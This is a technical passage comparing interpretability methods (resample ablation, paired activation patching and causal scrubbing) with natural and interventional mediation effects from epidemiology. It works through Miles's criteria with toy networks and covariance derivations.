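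Cov(β, M) = E[Cov(β, M | φ)] + Cov(E[β | φ], E[M | φ]).

The first term on the right is the drop when the sources share the cheese position. The second is the additional drop when the sources can come from any maze. If the channels depend only on the position of the cheese, all sources with the cheese in the same place supply the same activation, and the first term is zero. A first term of zero does not prove that the channels depend only on the cheese position, because they could also respond to the walls in a way that is unrelated to β.

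### What published experiments estimate

A method's name does not show which of these effects a researcher measured. For example, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) also uses "resample ablation" for paired patching.

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model on prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. In a plain resample ablation, they replaced a layer's output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts from the dataset. They then measured the score of the word to which the intact model gave the highest probability. They call the result a total effect because they treat the component's value as the treatment and let the change spread through all later layers, so it is the total effect of the activation on the output rather than of the input.

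Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. They drew two questions independently, except that the correct letters had to differ. They copied activations from the run on one question, the source, into the run on the other and measured the score of the source question's correct letter. Copying the activations of 45 components at once recovered most of the model's usual performance on that letter.

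Here the unit is the question c and the treatment is the correct letter. If a is the letter for the reference question and a' the letter for the source, the change is

Y(c, a, M(C', a')) − Y(c, a, M(c, a)).

The experiment replaces the question's own activation, M(c, a), with one from a random question, M(C', a'). This changes the letter and also removes the activation's dependence on the question. An extra run could separate the two effects by using the activation M(C'', a), where C'' is a random question whose correct letter is a. Going from M(c, a) to M(C'', a) gives the effect of removing the dependence alone, and going from M(C'', a) to M(C', a') gives an interventional indirect effect of the letter.

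*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also uses multiple-choice questions, but it pairs each prompt with an altered version that changes either the correct symbol or the correct content. The network runs on the altered version with some activations from the original. Since everything else in the question stays the same, this measures a pure natural indirect effect, in which only the mediator changes. The two alterations test a component's role separately for the symbol and the content.

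In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) draw explicitly on interventional mediation analysis. They train a small network, attached to a trained model, to represent concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft, as separate vectors. The output depends on the input only through these vectors.

To evaluate the result, they take two sets of test inputs whose labels differ because one concept replaces another that cannot occur with it. For each test input and each group of concept vectors, they draw 96 matches from each set, favoring inputs similar to that test input. They then combine vectors from different matches and record how the output changes when one group switches from the first set to the second. On the aircraft task, concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect, compared with 50.0% in an earlier design.

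These draws are random and independent across groups. During training, Rountree and colleagues also sample replacement vectors, from a generative model that receives the input and the opposite label. Two cases involve no random draw. If no test input is similar enough, the evaluation takes the nearest one, and in their experiments on bird photographs, they set concepts to zero or absent. Their formula for the indirect effect doesn't show a random draw, so a reader who looked only at the formula would take it for a natural effect.

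| Experiment | Source distribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | 15 other prompts from the dataset | Dependence removal |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Random question with a different correct letter | Interventional indirect effect combined with dependence removal |
| *When Models Decide and When They Bind* | Same question with a different correct symbol or content | Natural indirect effect |
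| *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, same cheese position | Random maze with the cheese in the same place | Removal of any dependence beyond the cheese position |
| *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, any cheese position | Any other maze | Dependence removal |
| Rountree and colleagues, aircraft and driving | Random similar inputs from two sets of labels | Interventional indirect effect |
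| Rountree and colleagues, birds | None, since the replacement is zero or absent | Zero ablation |

An arXiv search found no work that reads causal scrubbing as a randomized interventional effect, though one may exist elsewhere. Several works come close. McGrath and colleagues write resample ablation as an integral with the form of such an effect, but they do not make the connection. Asiaee places causal scrubbing near the boundary between testing a simplified explanation and measuring the effect of components, depending on the score. Geiger and colleagues include causal scrubbing in their general theory of interpretability methods, but they leave out probability because networks are deterministic. The interventional reading therefore rests on how well the definitions match, not on an established result.

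### Whether networks need a substitute for natural effects

Epidemiologists turned to interventional effects because of a difficulty that does not arise in networks. As McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know a network's causal model with certainty, can intervene on it at will and can read every variable. If three runs are enough to compute a natural effect exactly, it seems odd to replace it with an effect invented for people who cannot compute natural effects.

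This objection is correct when the question is about one specific change and a natural partner input exists. A researcher who wants to know how the noun in a sentence affects the next pronoun should change the noun and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Drawing the activation from a random sentence would introduce other, unrelated differences.

But a hypothesis about a network is often a claim about which features of the input a component carries. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a component that is supposed to detect whether the input is even. If that is all it does, its activation on one even number should work just as well on another, so for the input 8 there is no reason to choose 2 over 46 as the source. Drawing the source at random from the even numbers tests this prediction across all of them, while a fixed source would test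 it on only one.

Ordinary prose often has no matched counterfactual passage. Changing the subject of a news report, for example, would change most of its sentences, so no one can say which passage would have replaced it. An experimenter can still draw another report at random and test whether the component's activation has to come from the original by using the other report's activation instead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as estimating a natural indirect effect, which fits experiments with matched prompts better than those with random sources.

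Researchers can run any intervention on a network to compute Y(x, m), but they can still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. *Position* (2026) calls on interpretability researchers to disclose their assumptions and lists three that are common in activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric reflects the property of interest. Paired patching depends on these assumptions as much as resampling does.

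### Combinations that no input produces

Epidemiologists use the term positivity for the requirement, mentioned earlier, that every combination of values in a formula has some chance of occurring. A network returns an output even for combinations it would never reach without intervention, so the experiment can still be run when positivity fails, and the failure cannot be detected from the output.

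In the small network, the four inputs produce only four combinations of M and D, where D is the neuron that carries the treatment by the other route. Resampling M pairs each of the four reference inputs with each of the four sources, which gives 16 runs. In eight of them, M and D take a combination of values that no single input produces, such as M = 3 with D = 0. Of the other eight, one raises the output by 1 and one lowers it by 1, so their average change is zero. The whole drop of 0.375 therefore comes from the eight runs with combinations that no single input produces.

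McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation probably the most principled kind of ablation, because every replacement is an activation that the network actually produces. Zero ablation usually inserts an activation that the network would not produce. However, a resampled activation can be normal for its component and still be unusual in combination with the activations around it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names hidden states outside the network's usual distribution as one of the main risks of patching. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that mixing activations from two prompts may have had unintended effects in their experiment, where two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

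Later parts of the network may also change their behavior in response to the swap. McGrath and colleagues found that after they replaced one attention layer, another often compensated for part of its effect, while other layers stopped suppressing the favored word as strongly. At middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. The drop after resampling measures the component's contribution minus any compensation by the rest of the network, which may never occur in normal operation, when no layer is replaced. An intervention can also overstate a component's contribution. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a set of directions changed behavior through a dormant pathway, not through the one that carried the feature.

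Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing sources and components carefully. Rountree and colleagues replace the two concepts that change places as a single group, so no combined input is labeled as both climbing and diving. They also compare two sets of inputs only if each contains at least 100, and they prefer similar inputs as matches. Their training procedure has a harder problem because it requires a concept vector given the same input and the opposite label, but a deterministic network produces only one vector for each input. The generative model has to infer the missing vector from other inputs.

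Another check is to compare the ablation's effect with that of a random change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* examines how much of an intervention's effect would follow from any change of the same size at the same place. If such a random change does as much damage as the resampled activation, the damage is weak evidence that the component carried anything specific.

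Restricting the sources can remove the unnatural combinations altogether, but it can also remove what the researcher wanted to measure. In the small network, sources with the same treatment as the reference input produce only combinations of M and D that occur normally, and the drop falls to 0. These swaps never change the information in M about the treatment, so they can't show whether the output depends on it. Because D also carries the treatment, any swap that does change this information makes M inconsistent with D.

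## When the resampled answer differs from the natural effect

When prompts share a template, a source with the same sentence frame gives a natural indirect effect, and a source with a random frame gives an interventional one. On the small network used so far, both effects average 2. In other networks they can differ in size or sign. Resampling can also produce an effect even when no single context has one.

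### The gap as a covariance

Suppose that under treatment a = 1 the outcome is a straight-line function of the activation:

Y(c, 1, m) = α(c) + β(c)m.

Here β(c) is how much one unit of activation changes the outcome in context c. Let Δ(c) = M(c, 1) − M(c, 0) be the amount by which the treatment moves the activation in that context. Paired patching takes both from the same context, so the average natural indirect effect is

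NIE = E[β(C)Δ(C)].

With resampling, the activations come from an independent context C', so the average splits into a product:

IIE = E[β(C)] E[Δ(C')].

C' has the same distribution as C, so subtracting gives

NIE − IIE = Cov(β(C), Δ(C)).

The gap is positive if the treatment moves the activation most in the contexts where the outcome is most sensitive to the activation. Suppose a city gives families housing vouchers to help them leave poor neighborhoods. The families who find it easiest to move may also gain most from a new neighborhood, and drawing each family's neighborhood at random would remove that correlation. The gap is zero if β or Δ is the same in every context, or if both vary but are uncorrelated. In the small network, M = c + 2a, so Δ is 2 in both contexts and the two effects are equal.

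In the aspirin example, the interventional indirect effect is 0.15. The natural indirect effect is 0.20 if all 20 patients who would take aspirin without the drug are prone to the headaches it causes, 0.30 if half are, and 0.40 if none are. The gap is therefore 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, and the trial cannot show which.

If the outcome is not a straight-line function of the activation, the same subtraction works one activation value at a time:

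NIE − IIE = Σ_m Cov(1[M(C, 1) = m] − 1[M(C, 0) = m], Y(C, 1, m)),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The value m can be a list of thousands of numbers, as it is for a whole layer. A gap can arise whenever the contexts that produce a certain activation differ from other contexts in how they respond to it.

### An effect that no context has

In one example, a network takes a binary treatment a and a context c that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A component computes m = M(c, a) = c·a, and the network outputs Y = (1 − c)m. The intact network outputs 0 on all four inputs, so the treatment has no total effect.

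To measure the indirect effect, an experimenter runs the network under a = 1 and compares an activation from a treated source with one from the same source context without treatment. The reference and source contexts can combine in four ways:

| Reference c | Source c' | M(c', 1) | M(c', 0) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
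| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Paired patching uses only the two rows where the contexts are the same, and the result is 0 in each. Drawing sources from all contexts weights all four rows equally, which gives an average of 1/4. Matching the sources on c gives 0 again.

The treatment changes the activation only when c = 1, and the activation changes the output only when c = 0, so no context has both steps of an indirect effect. Resampling combines the first step from one context with the second step from another. In the formula, β is 1 − c and Δ is c, so their covariance is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, which equals the gap.

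Plain resample ablation is affected too. With sources drawn from all four inputs, the average replacement is 1/4 and the average output rises from 0 to 1/8. This rise shows that the output can respond to the component, but not that the component carries any influence of the treatment, or of anything else in the input, to the output of the intact network.

### The sharp null and monotonicity criteria

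Miles proposes conditions that a measure of indirect effects should meet. He begins with a single unit, which is a patient in medicine and a context here. The treatment has an indirect effect on a unit if it changes the unit's mediator and that particular change alters the unit's outcome. The sharp mediational null is the claim that no unit has such an effect:

Y(a, M(1)) = Y(a, M(0)) for every unit, both for a = 0 and for a = 1.

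A measure satisfies the sharp null criterion if it is zero whenever this claim is true. The average natural indirect effect satisfies it because it is an average of individual effects that are all zero. The interventional indirect effect fails it, since it is nonzero in the two-context network even though the claim is true there.

Some statisticians object to quantities such as Y(1, M(0)), which combine two conflicting treatments. Miles therefore adds a "sharper" null that avoids them. It holds if, for every unit, either the treatment leaves the mediator unchanged or no change in the mediator affects the outcome. Suppose a treatment moves an activation from −2 to −1, and the output responds only to activations above 0. The sharp null is true because this change doesn't affect the output, but the sharper null is false because raising the activation above 0 would. The sharper null is true in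 the two-context network, so the interventional effect fails under either definition of the null.

The monotonicity criterion requires that the measure not be negative if no unit's indirect effect is negative, and not be positive if no unit's indirect effect is positive. Any measure that meets this criterion also meets the sharp null criterion, because when every individual effect is zero, both conditions apply and the measure must be zero.

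Setting an activation to a constant can also violate the sharp null criterion. Epidemiologists call the total effect minus the controlled direct effect the portion eliminated, the part of the treatment's effect that would disappear if everyone had the same mediator value. Let a component compute M = c and let the output be Y = a·m, again with two equally likely contexts. The treatment's average effect is 1/2, and zero ablation removes all of it even though the treatment never changes the component. Miles explains that the portion eliminated can reflect either mediation or an interaction between treatment and mediator, and doesn't show which.

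A result of 0 violates neither of Miles's criteria, even when an effect exists. Let the context be a sign s, equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let M = s·a and Y = s·m. The intact network outputs a, and all of the treatment's influence passes through the component. Paired patching gives 1 in every context. Resampling gives an average of 0, because the signs of the source and reference agree only half the time. The component's encoding of the treatment depends on the context, so an activation from another context may have the opposite meaning.

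### Upstream components as confounders

A network has a treatment-induced confounder, like the drug's headaches, when an upstream component L responds to the treatment and affects both the component under study and, by another route, the output. Such components are common in transformers, where many later layers can read what one early layer computed.

Theorem 1 in Miles's paper shows that the interventional indirect effect fails all three criteria even under strong assumptions, namely that the unobserved influences on each variable are independent of those on the others and that every needed combination of values can occur. Miles proves this with an invented population in which the treatment affects the mediator for some people and the mediator affects the outcome only for others. Nobody in this population has an indirect effect, but the interventional indirect effect can come arbitrarily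 close to 1/4 or −1/4.

Removing the randomness from his mediator turns the example into a small network. L is 1 if c and a are equal. M is 1 if a or L is 1. With a = 1, the output is 1 if L or M is 1, and with a = 0, it is 1 only if both are.

| c | a | L | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When c = 0, the treatment does not change M. When c = 1, it changes M from 0 to 1, but L already determines the output under either treatment, so changing M has no effect. Paired patching therefore gives 0 in both contexts. With random sources and a = 1, the output depends on M in half the reference contexts, and the treatment raises the average activation by 1/2, so the interventional indirect effect is 1/4.

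Theorem 2 adds an assumption that rules out such complete separation: if the treatment moves the mediator for someone and the mediator can move the outcome for someone, then at least one person has an indirect effect. The interventional effect now satisfies the sharp null criterion, but it can still have the wrong sign. An example with three kinds of context shows how:

| Share of contexts | M(c, 0) | M(c, 1) | Output | Indirect effect |
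|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | m | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | m | 1 |

No context has a negative indirect effect, and the natural average is 0.20. Under resampling, the output responds to the activation in 60% of reference contexts. The activation is 1 in 20% of sources with the treatment and 40% without it, so the interventional effect is 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.12. A researcher would correctly conclude that some contexts have an indirect effect but would get its direction wrong.

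The problem can arise even without a treatment-induced confounder. Theorem 3 assumes there is no such confounder and none of the usual kinds of confounding, but it does not assume cross-world independence. The interventional effect again fails every criterion. In a network version, the context consists of two independent digits, c₁ and c₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With the treatment, M = c₂ and Y = c₁m. Without it, M is c₂ if c₁ = 1 and 1 if c₁ = 0, while Y is always 0.

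In this network, the treatment changes the activation only when c₁ = 0, where the output does not depend on the activation. The natural indirect effect is therefore 0 in every context, but the interventional effect is ½ × (½ − ¾) = −1/8. Swapping activations between contexts under the same treatment would not reveal this difference, since the average output stays at 1/4 with the treatment and 0 without it. The effects differ because the activation under one treatment is associated with the output's sensitivity to it under the other.

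By Theorem 4, the natural indirect effect, the interventional one and the portion eliminated are all equal if the assumptions of Theorem 3 hold and treatment and mediator do not interact. No interaction here means that, among people with the same covariates and the same M(0), the average effect of the treatment on the outcome is the same at every mediator level. Researchers can then estimate the natural effect directly, so, as Miles observes, the interventional effect has no clear advantage as a measure of mediation.

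Theorem 5 extends these equalities to cases with a treatment-induced confounder. The equality between the natural indirect effect and the portion eliminated still holds, but the equality with the interventional effect does not hold in general. The two-context network is a counterexample. Its output, (1 − c)m, does not contain a, so treatment and mediator do not interact, yet with c as the confounder, the natural effect is 0 and the interventional effect is 1/4.

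The gap remains if a second upstream component copies the treatment and adds it to the output, so that the confounder responds to the treatment. It also remains, though its size changes slightly, if a little randomness in M lets both of its values occur in every context. The proof replaces M's distribution at each level of the confounder with its distribution across all levels, which discards the association between M and the confounder that produces the gap. So when an upstream component feeds both M and the output, a lack of interaction between a and m is not enough to justify resampling.

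Two results in the supplement to Miles's paper give conditions that suit networks better. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the natural and interventional indirect effects are equal if the confounder does not change the mediator's average effect on the outcome. In a network, this means that L may add to the output but may not change how strongly the output responds to M. In the second result, the interventional effect satisfies both null criteria if, for every unit, any two values of the mediator lead to different outcomes under at least one treatment. Miles doubts that researchers could often know this about patients, but with a network they can at least check it on a dataset by writing in different activations for each context.

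### How unusual these cases are

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such counterexamples. They argued that the interventional effect would be nonzero without natural indirect effects only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from the people whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that anyone who excludes such settings must state that as an assumption, and Theorem 2 shows that the direction remains uncertain even under that assumption.

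Their argument has some force against complete separation, but partial separation can distort the result nearly as much. Suppose the treatment raises the activation by 1 in 55% of contexts, the output rises one-for-one with the activation in 55%, and 10% of contexts belong to both groups. The natural indirect effect is 0.10, while the interventional one is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. The sharp null is false here, but resampling makes the indirect effect look about three times as large as it is.

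Such divisions are plausible in networks. A threshold in a later layer can let a component affect the output in some contexts but not in others, and a component may do different jobs in different contexts. Suppose an attention head carries a noun's gender only in long sentences, because another head does so in short ones, and later layers use the first head's output in short sentences only to decide between singular and plural. An activation from a long sentence could then disrupt the prediction in a short one, and the disruption could depend on the noun's gender. In that case the experiment would show an indirect effect of gender through the head, even if gender never affects the output through that head in either kind of sentence.

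Training works against complete separation. It adjusts a component according to how the component affects the loss, so there is little benefit in computing information on inputs where no later layer uses it. This should often make the covariance positive, in which case resampling would underestimate the natural effect rather than show an effect where there is none. But training optimizes the network's whole task, and the experimenter's treatment may have little to do with the component's main function. For example, changing a noun can change an activation that serves some other purpose. These arguments make gaps in networks seem less unusual than complete separation would be among patients, but only measurements on trained networks can establish how common they are.

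### Detecting a gap from averages

Researchers can sometimes detect a difference between natural and interventional effects in a trial without estimating any natural effect. Natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (TE), and interventional direct and indirect effects add up to the overall effect (OE). If TE and OE differ, at least one natural effect must differ from its interventional counterpart. Researchers can estimate TE and OE without assuming cross-world independence, provided they have measured any treatment-induced confounder and the other assumptions hold.

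The difference has a simple form when the outcome is a straight-line function of the mediator. Let β₁ be the slope with the treatment and β₀ the slope without it. Then

TE − OE = Cov(β₁, M(1)) − Cov(β₀, M(0)).

Each covariance involves only one treatment, so a trial can provide information about it. In the aspirin example, the difference is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, which proves that the two decompositions disagree even when the natural effects are unknown.

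The total and overall effects can be equal even when the natural and interventional effects differ, because the gap in the direct effect can cancel the gap in the indirect effect. In the network with two digits, the total and overall effects are both 1/4, but the natural direct and indirect effects are 1/4 and 0, while the interventional ones are 3/8 and −1/8. Real trial data also has sampling error, so a small estimated difference may be due to chance, and a real difference may go unnoticed.

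An experimenter can apply the same test to a network by comparing intact runs with runs whose activations come from random contexts under the same treatment. This is a useful quick check for someone who already has resampled results. When matched partners exist, comparing those results with paired patching is better because it directly measures the gap in the indirect effect.

### Effects that respect the sharp null

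Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, keeps random draws but uses them to replace the information that passes along particular links, rather than replacing a variable for everything downstream. He compares this to an audit study, in which researchers send employers résumés with randomly varied names. The name changes what an employer learns about the applicant's race or gender without changing any actual applicant.

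With a treatment-induced confounder L, the treatment can affect the outcome directly, through L alone, through M alone, or through L and then M. The two routes through L are hard to separate because doing so requires knowing the same patient's L both with and without the treatment. Díaz fills in one of the two values with a random draw from the distribution of L under the relevant treatment.

Díaz proves that the resulting measure for each route is zero whenever the treatment has no influence along that route for anyone. He gives one version for the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment and another based on the covariance between treatment and outcome. He also proves that the covariance version has the right sign when all individual effects along a route are in the same direction. His measures for both routes through M are 0 in the network with L above, where ordinary resampling gave 1/4.

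The four measures do not add up to the total effect when the treatment acts both through L alone and through L and then M. The remainder belongs to neither route on its own. The measures for patients also do not correspond to any treatment a doctor could give. Díaz accepts this because he wants to describe mechanisms, and he refers readers who want effects of feasible actions to separable effects.

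The random draw is less necessary in networks, because an experimenter can store L from both runs, give one value to M and the other to the output, and compute the natural effect along each route exactly. The draw is still useful for text that has no matched partner.

### Choosing between unmatched, matched and paired sources

Paired patching tests whether the component carries the treatment's influence in the contexts under study. If each prompt has a credible partner, it gives the effect in each context, and the average of these effects satisfies all of Miles's criteria. The result applies only to the change that the pair makes, and it cannot show whether an activation from one context would work in another.

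Unmatched sources can show that without a matched partner for each input. The resulting estimate depends on the output's average response and the average change in the activation, so it describes a mediation effect only if the covariance between the two is negligible.

Matched sources lie between these choices. Let the experimenter sort contexts into groups g and draw each source from the reference context's own group. In the straight-line case, the remaining gap is the average covariance within groups, E[Cov(β, Δ | g)]. Matching changes the interventional effect by

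IIE(matched) − IIE(unmatched) = Cov(E[β | g], E[Δ | g]).

A good matching variable therefore predicts both how far the treatment moves the activation and how strongly the output responds. A variable that predicts only one of these does not reduce the gap. Sentence length would help in the example with two attention heads. Very fine groups remove more of the covariance but leave fewer sources to draw from.

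Matching sources on an upstream component can move the answer further from the natural effect. In the network with L, suppose the experimenter runs each reference context with a = 1, notes the value of L, and accepts only sources with that value. For the reference context c = 0, L is 0. The treated source with L = 0 also has c = 0, but the untreated source with L = 0 has c = 1, so the comparison mixes two contexts. The change is 1 for c = 0 and 0 for c = 1. The average is therefore 1/2, which is further from the natural effect than the unmatched answer of 1/4.

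The remedy is to match treated sources on the reference context's value of L with the treatment, and untreated sources on its value without the treatment. In this network, that selects the same context both times and gives an effect of 0. Miles proves more generally, under the assumptions of Theorem 1, that matching on the observed confounder still fails the criteria, while matching on its value under each treatment recovers the natural indirect effect. He notes that the effect defined by the second kind of matching cannot be identified from patient data, but in a network we can obtain both values of L with two runs.

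If partners exist, the safest choice is to run paired and unmatched patching on the same reference contexts. In the straight-line case, the two results for context c differ by

β(c)(Δ(c) − E[Δ]),

and the average of these differences is the covariance. Comparing contexts one by one shows where the gap comes from, and it also reveals differences that cancel in the average. In the two-context network, both methods give 0 when c = 1. When c = 0, paired patching gives 0 and resampling gives 1/2, so the output responds to the component there but the treatment does not move it.

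Without partners, an experimenter can compare unmatched sources with sources matched on one or more features. If matching changes the answer a lot, the unmatched answer depended on differences between contexts, and the matched features indicate which differences. If matching changes the answer little or not at all, the result is harder to interpret, because the contexts may still differ in an unmatched feature.

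## What causal scrubbing estimates

Experimenters can bring a resampled effect closer to the natural one by choosing source inputs that match the reference input on a feature. Causal scrubbing also matches inputs on features, but to test the claim that a component represents a certain feature and nothing else. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced the method, which scores a hypothesis by how much of the network's performance remains after all the swaps the hypothesis permits.

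### A hypothesis as two graphs

To test a hypothesis this way, a researcher has to write it as two graphs and a correspondence between them:

- The network graph shows the network as a set of calculations, with an arrow wherever one calculation uses the result of another.
- The interpretation graph is a simpler set of calculations that a person can understand. Each node computes a feature of the input, φ, such as whether the first number is greater than 3.
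- The correspondence matches every node of the interpretation graph to a different node of the network graph. Wherever an arrow joins two nodes in the interpretation, an arrow must also join their partners in the network.

Each input comes with its correct label, so the network graph can end in the loss. If the researcher thinks the network follows an imperfect rule of thumb, the interpretation should follow the same rule and make the same mistakes.

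*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) gives an example in which the input is three numbers. Components A, B and C each read the input, and D combines their results. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B whether the second does, and D whether at least one of the two does. C has no counterpart in the interpretation, so the hypothesis implies that C is unimportant. It also implies that the second and third numbers are unimportant to A, even though A reads them.

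The correspondence pairs A with a feature but does not specify which activation stands for "true". Causal scrubbing uses the feature only to group inputs by its value, so "A represents whether the first number exceeds 3" and "A represents whether the first number is at most 3" lead to the same test.

Researchers may also redraw the network graph, as long as the new graph computes the same result for every input. For example, they can split an activation into its part along one direction and the remainder, then claim that only the first part matters. Or they can split it into a predicted value and the prediction error. This freedom lets them test many kinds of claim, but Chan and colleagues call it one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. Two graphs of the same network can allow different swaps and give different scores.

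### The recursive algorithm

The algorithm works backward from the output. A component's parents are the components or inputs that feed directly into it. A parent is important if the interpretation graph contains the corresponding arrow.

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and keep its label for scoring. Start at the output, with the reference as the current input.
2. For each important parent, draw a source input that has the same value of that parent's φ as the current input.
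3. For the unimportant parents, draw a random input from the whole dataset and take their activations on it. By default, all the unimportant parents of one component share the same random input.
4. Move to each important parent, make its source the current input, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for its own parents. Stop on reaching the network's input.
5. Compute the activations forward from these inputs to the output, and record the outcome.

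The average outcome over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation.

In the three-number example, suppose the reference input is (5, 2, 7), for which the right answer is "true" because 5 exceeds 3. The source for D only has to share that answer, so it could be (1, 8, 0). The source for A must agree with (1, 8, 0) on whether the first number exceeds 3. Since 1 does not, the source for A could be (3, 9, 4). The source for B must have a second number above 3, because 8 is, so it could be (0, 6, 1). The activation of C can come from any input.

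In this run, A computes "false" and B computes "true", the reverse of what they compute on the reference input, but the output is still "true". Each source has to agree with the input one step closer to the output, not with the reference, so differences from the reference can build up over several steps. A then gets its first number from an input with the same first number as A's source, and its other two numbers from another random input.

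An ordinary run of the network uses one input throughout, so it cannot combine activations from different inputs as causal scrubbing does. We can instead picture the network as a tree with a separate copy of the input at the start of every path to the output. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and so can the computation the algorithm requires.

The algorithm also resamples the unimportant parents instead of setting them to zero. Redwood Research explains that calling a component unimportant usually means its activations carry no relevant information about the current input, and that resampling removes only the information about that input. Zero ablation would also remove variation that the network may still need.

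The *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives an example of a network with three components. The network normally uses the first two, but it learned in training to use the third whenever the second is switched off. Zero ablation of the second component therefore does little damage, which makes the component look irrelevant. Resampling the second component's activation does not make it look switched off, so the network does not use the third, and performance drops.

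### The scrubbed expectation as an interventional average

Suppose the hypothesis concerns only one component, and the rest of the network runs on the reference input. The scrubbed expectation is then

S = Σ_x P(x) Σ_x' P(x' | φ(x') = φ(x)) Y(x, M(x')).

The first sum runs over reference inputs and the second over sources that share the reference's value of φ. Grouping the sources by the activation they produce gives

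S = Σ_x P(x) Σ_m P(M = m | φ(x)) Y(x, m).

S is the average outcome when each input's mediator value is drawn at random from inputs with the same value of φ. It has the same form as the epidemiologists' E[Y(a, G(a))], in which each patient receives a mediator value drawn at random from patients with the same covariates. If φ has the same value for every input, the formula reduces to plain resample ablation. If every input has a different value of φ, each input can only be its own source, so S is the intact model's average outcome.

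In the aspirin example, drawing each patient's aspirin intake at random from all patients on the drug led to 15 fewer recoveries, while drawing it within groups of equally headache-prone patients led to no loss. An epidemiologist uses headache-proneness as a covariate because it is associated with both aspirin use and recovery. A researcher scrubbing a network would take the same result as support for the hypothesis that a patient's aspirin intake has to match only her headache-proneness.

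The groups therefore have different roles in the two fields. Epidemiologists usually choose covariates to address confounding, and a poor choice can bias their estimate of another quantity. In causal scrubbing, φ is the claim under test. A wrong φ makes the scrubbed expectation differ from the intact average, and the researcher takes this difference as evidence against the claim. The scrubbed expectation is not biased, because it is still the exact average outcome under swaps within that φ.

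With several components, the outcome depends on all n copies of the input in the tree, so

S = E[Y_tree(X₁, …, Xₙ)].

The hypothesis and the dataset together determine the joint distribution of these copies. A fully written hypothesis therefore specifies the distribution of interventions used to score it, as Asiaee recommended.

### What the swaps preserve

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix gives two results about this joint distribution. By Lemma 1, the values that reach each node of the interpretation under scrubbing have the same joint distribution as if the whole interpretation ran on one random input from the dataset.

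The proof depends on a simpler fact: the source input at every node follows the dataset distribution. This is true at the output, where the algorithm draws the reference from the dataset. Suppose it is also true of the current input at some later step. The algorithm looks up that input's value of φ and draws a source from the inputs that share it. Averaged over current inputs, the probability of drawing x' is

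Σ_v P(φ = v) P(x' | φ = v) = P(x').

The fact therefore also holds one step further back, and so on through the whole tree. For example, let the inputs be digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and let φ be whether the digit exceeds 3. A source above 3 is needed 60% of the time, and it is equally likely to be any of the six digits above 3, so each of those digits has probability 0.6/6 = 0.1. Each of the other four has probability 0.4/4 = 0.1.

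The random draw G(a) in epidemiology also leaves the distribution unchanged. But the lemma covers only the features in the interpretation, not the network's activations. If two components share information that the hypothesis leaves out, and their activations come from different source inputs, the next component can receive a combination that no single input produces.

Using the reference input in every copy would satisfy Lemma 1 but change nothing, so the lemma alone does not make the test demanding. By Theorem 2, scrubbing instead gives the copies the maximum-entropy distribution among those that satisfy Lemma 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is, so the copies are as unrelated to each other as the hypothesis allows.

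Entropy measures the size of this constraint. Suppose scrubbing requires two copies of a random digit to agree only on whether they exceed 3. One digit has 3.32 bits of entropy, so the pair would have 3.32 bits if the copies had to be equal and 6.64 if they were independent. Whether a digit exceeds 3 has 0.97 bits of entropy, and the copies share only this information, so the scrubbed pair has 6.64 − 0.97 = 5.67 bits.

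The proof of Theorem 2 moves through the tree from the output toward the inputs. At each node, the new draws depend on the rest of the tree only through that node's feature, so they add as much entropy as possible. With a finite number of possible inputs, only one distribution reaches the maximum.

### A worked example

Let each input be two digits, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9. Component A computes whether x₁ exceeds 3, and component B computes whether x₂ does. The network outputs "true" if at least one component's output is true. The correct label follows the same rule, so the intact network makes no errors.

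The hypothesis is that only x₁ matters. Scrubbing takes A from a source input that agrees on whether x₁ exceeds 3, and B from a random input. If x₁ exceeds 3, which happens with probability 0.6, the output is "true" whatever B computes, so there is no error. Otherwise, the label and the output depend on whether two independent digits, one for each, exceed 3. The label and the output then disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the scrubbed error is 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192.

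To judge this number, Redwood Research places the scrubbed loss on a scale. The intact loss is 100%, and the loss after randomly shuffling the labels is 0%:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss).

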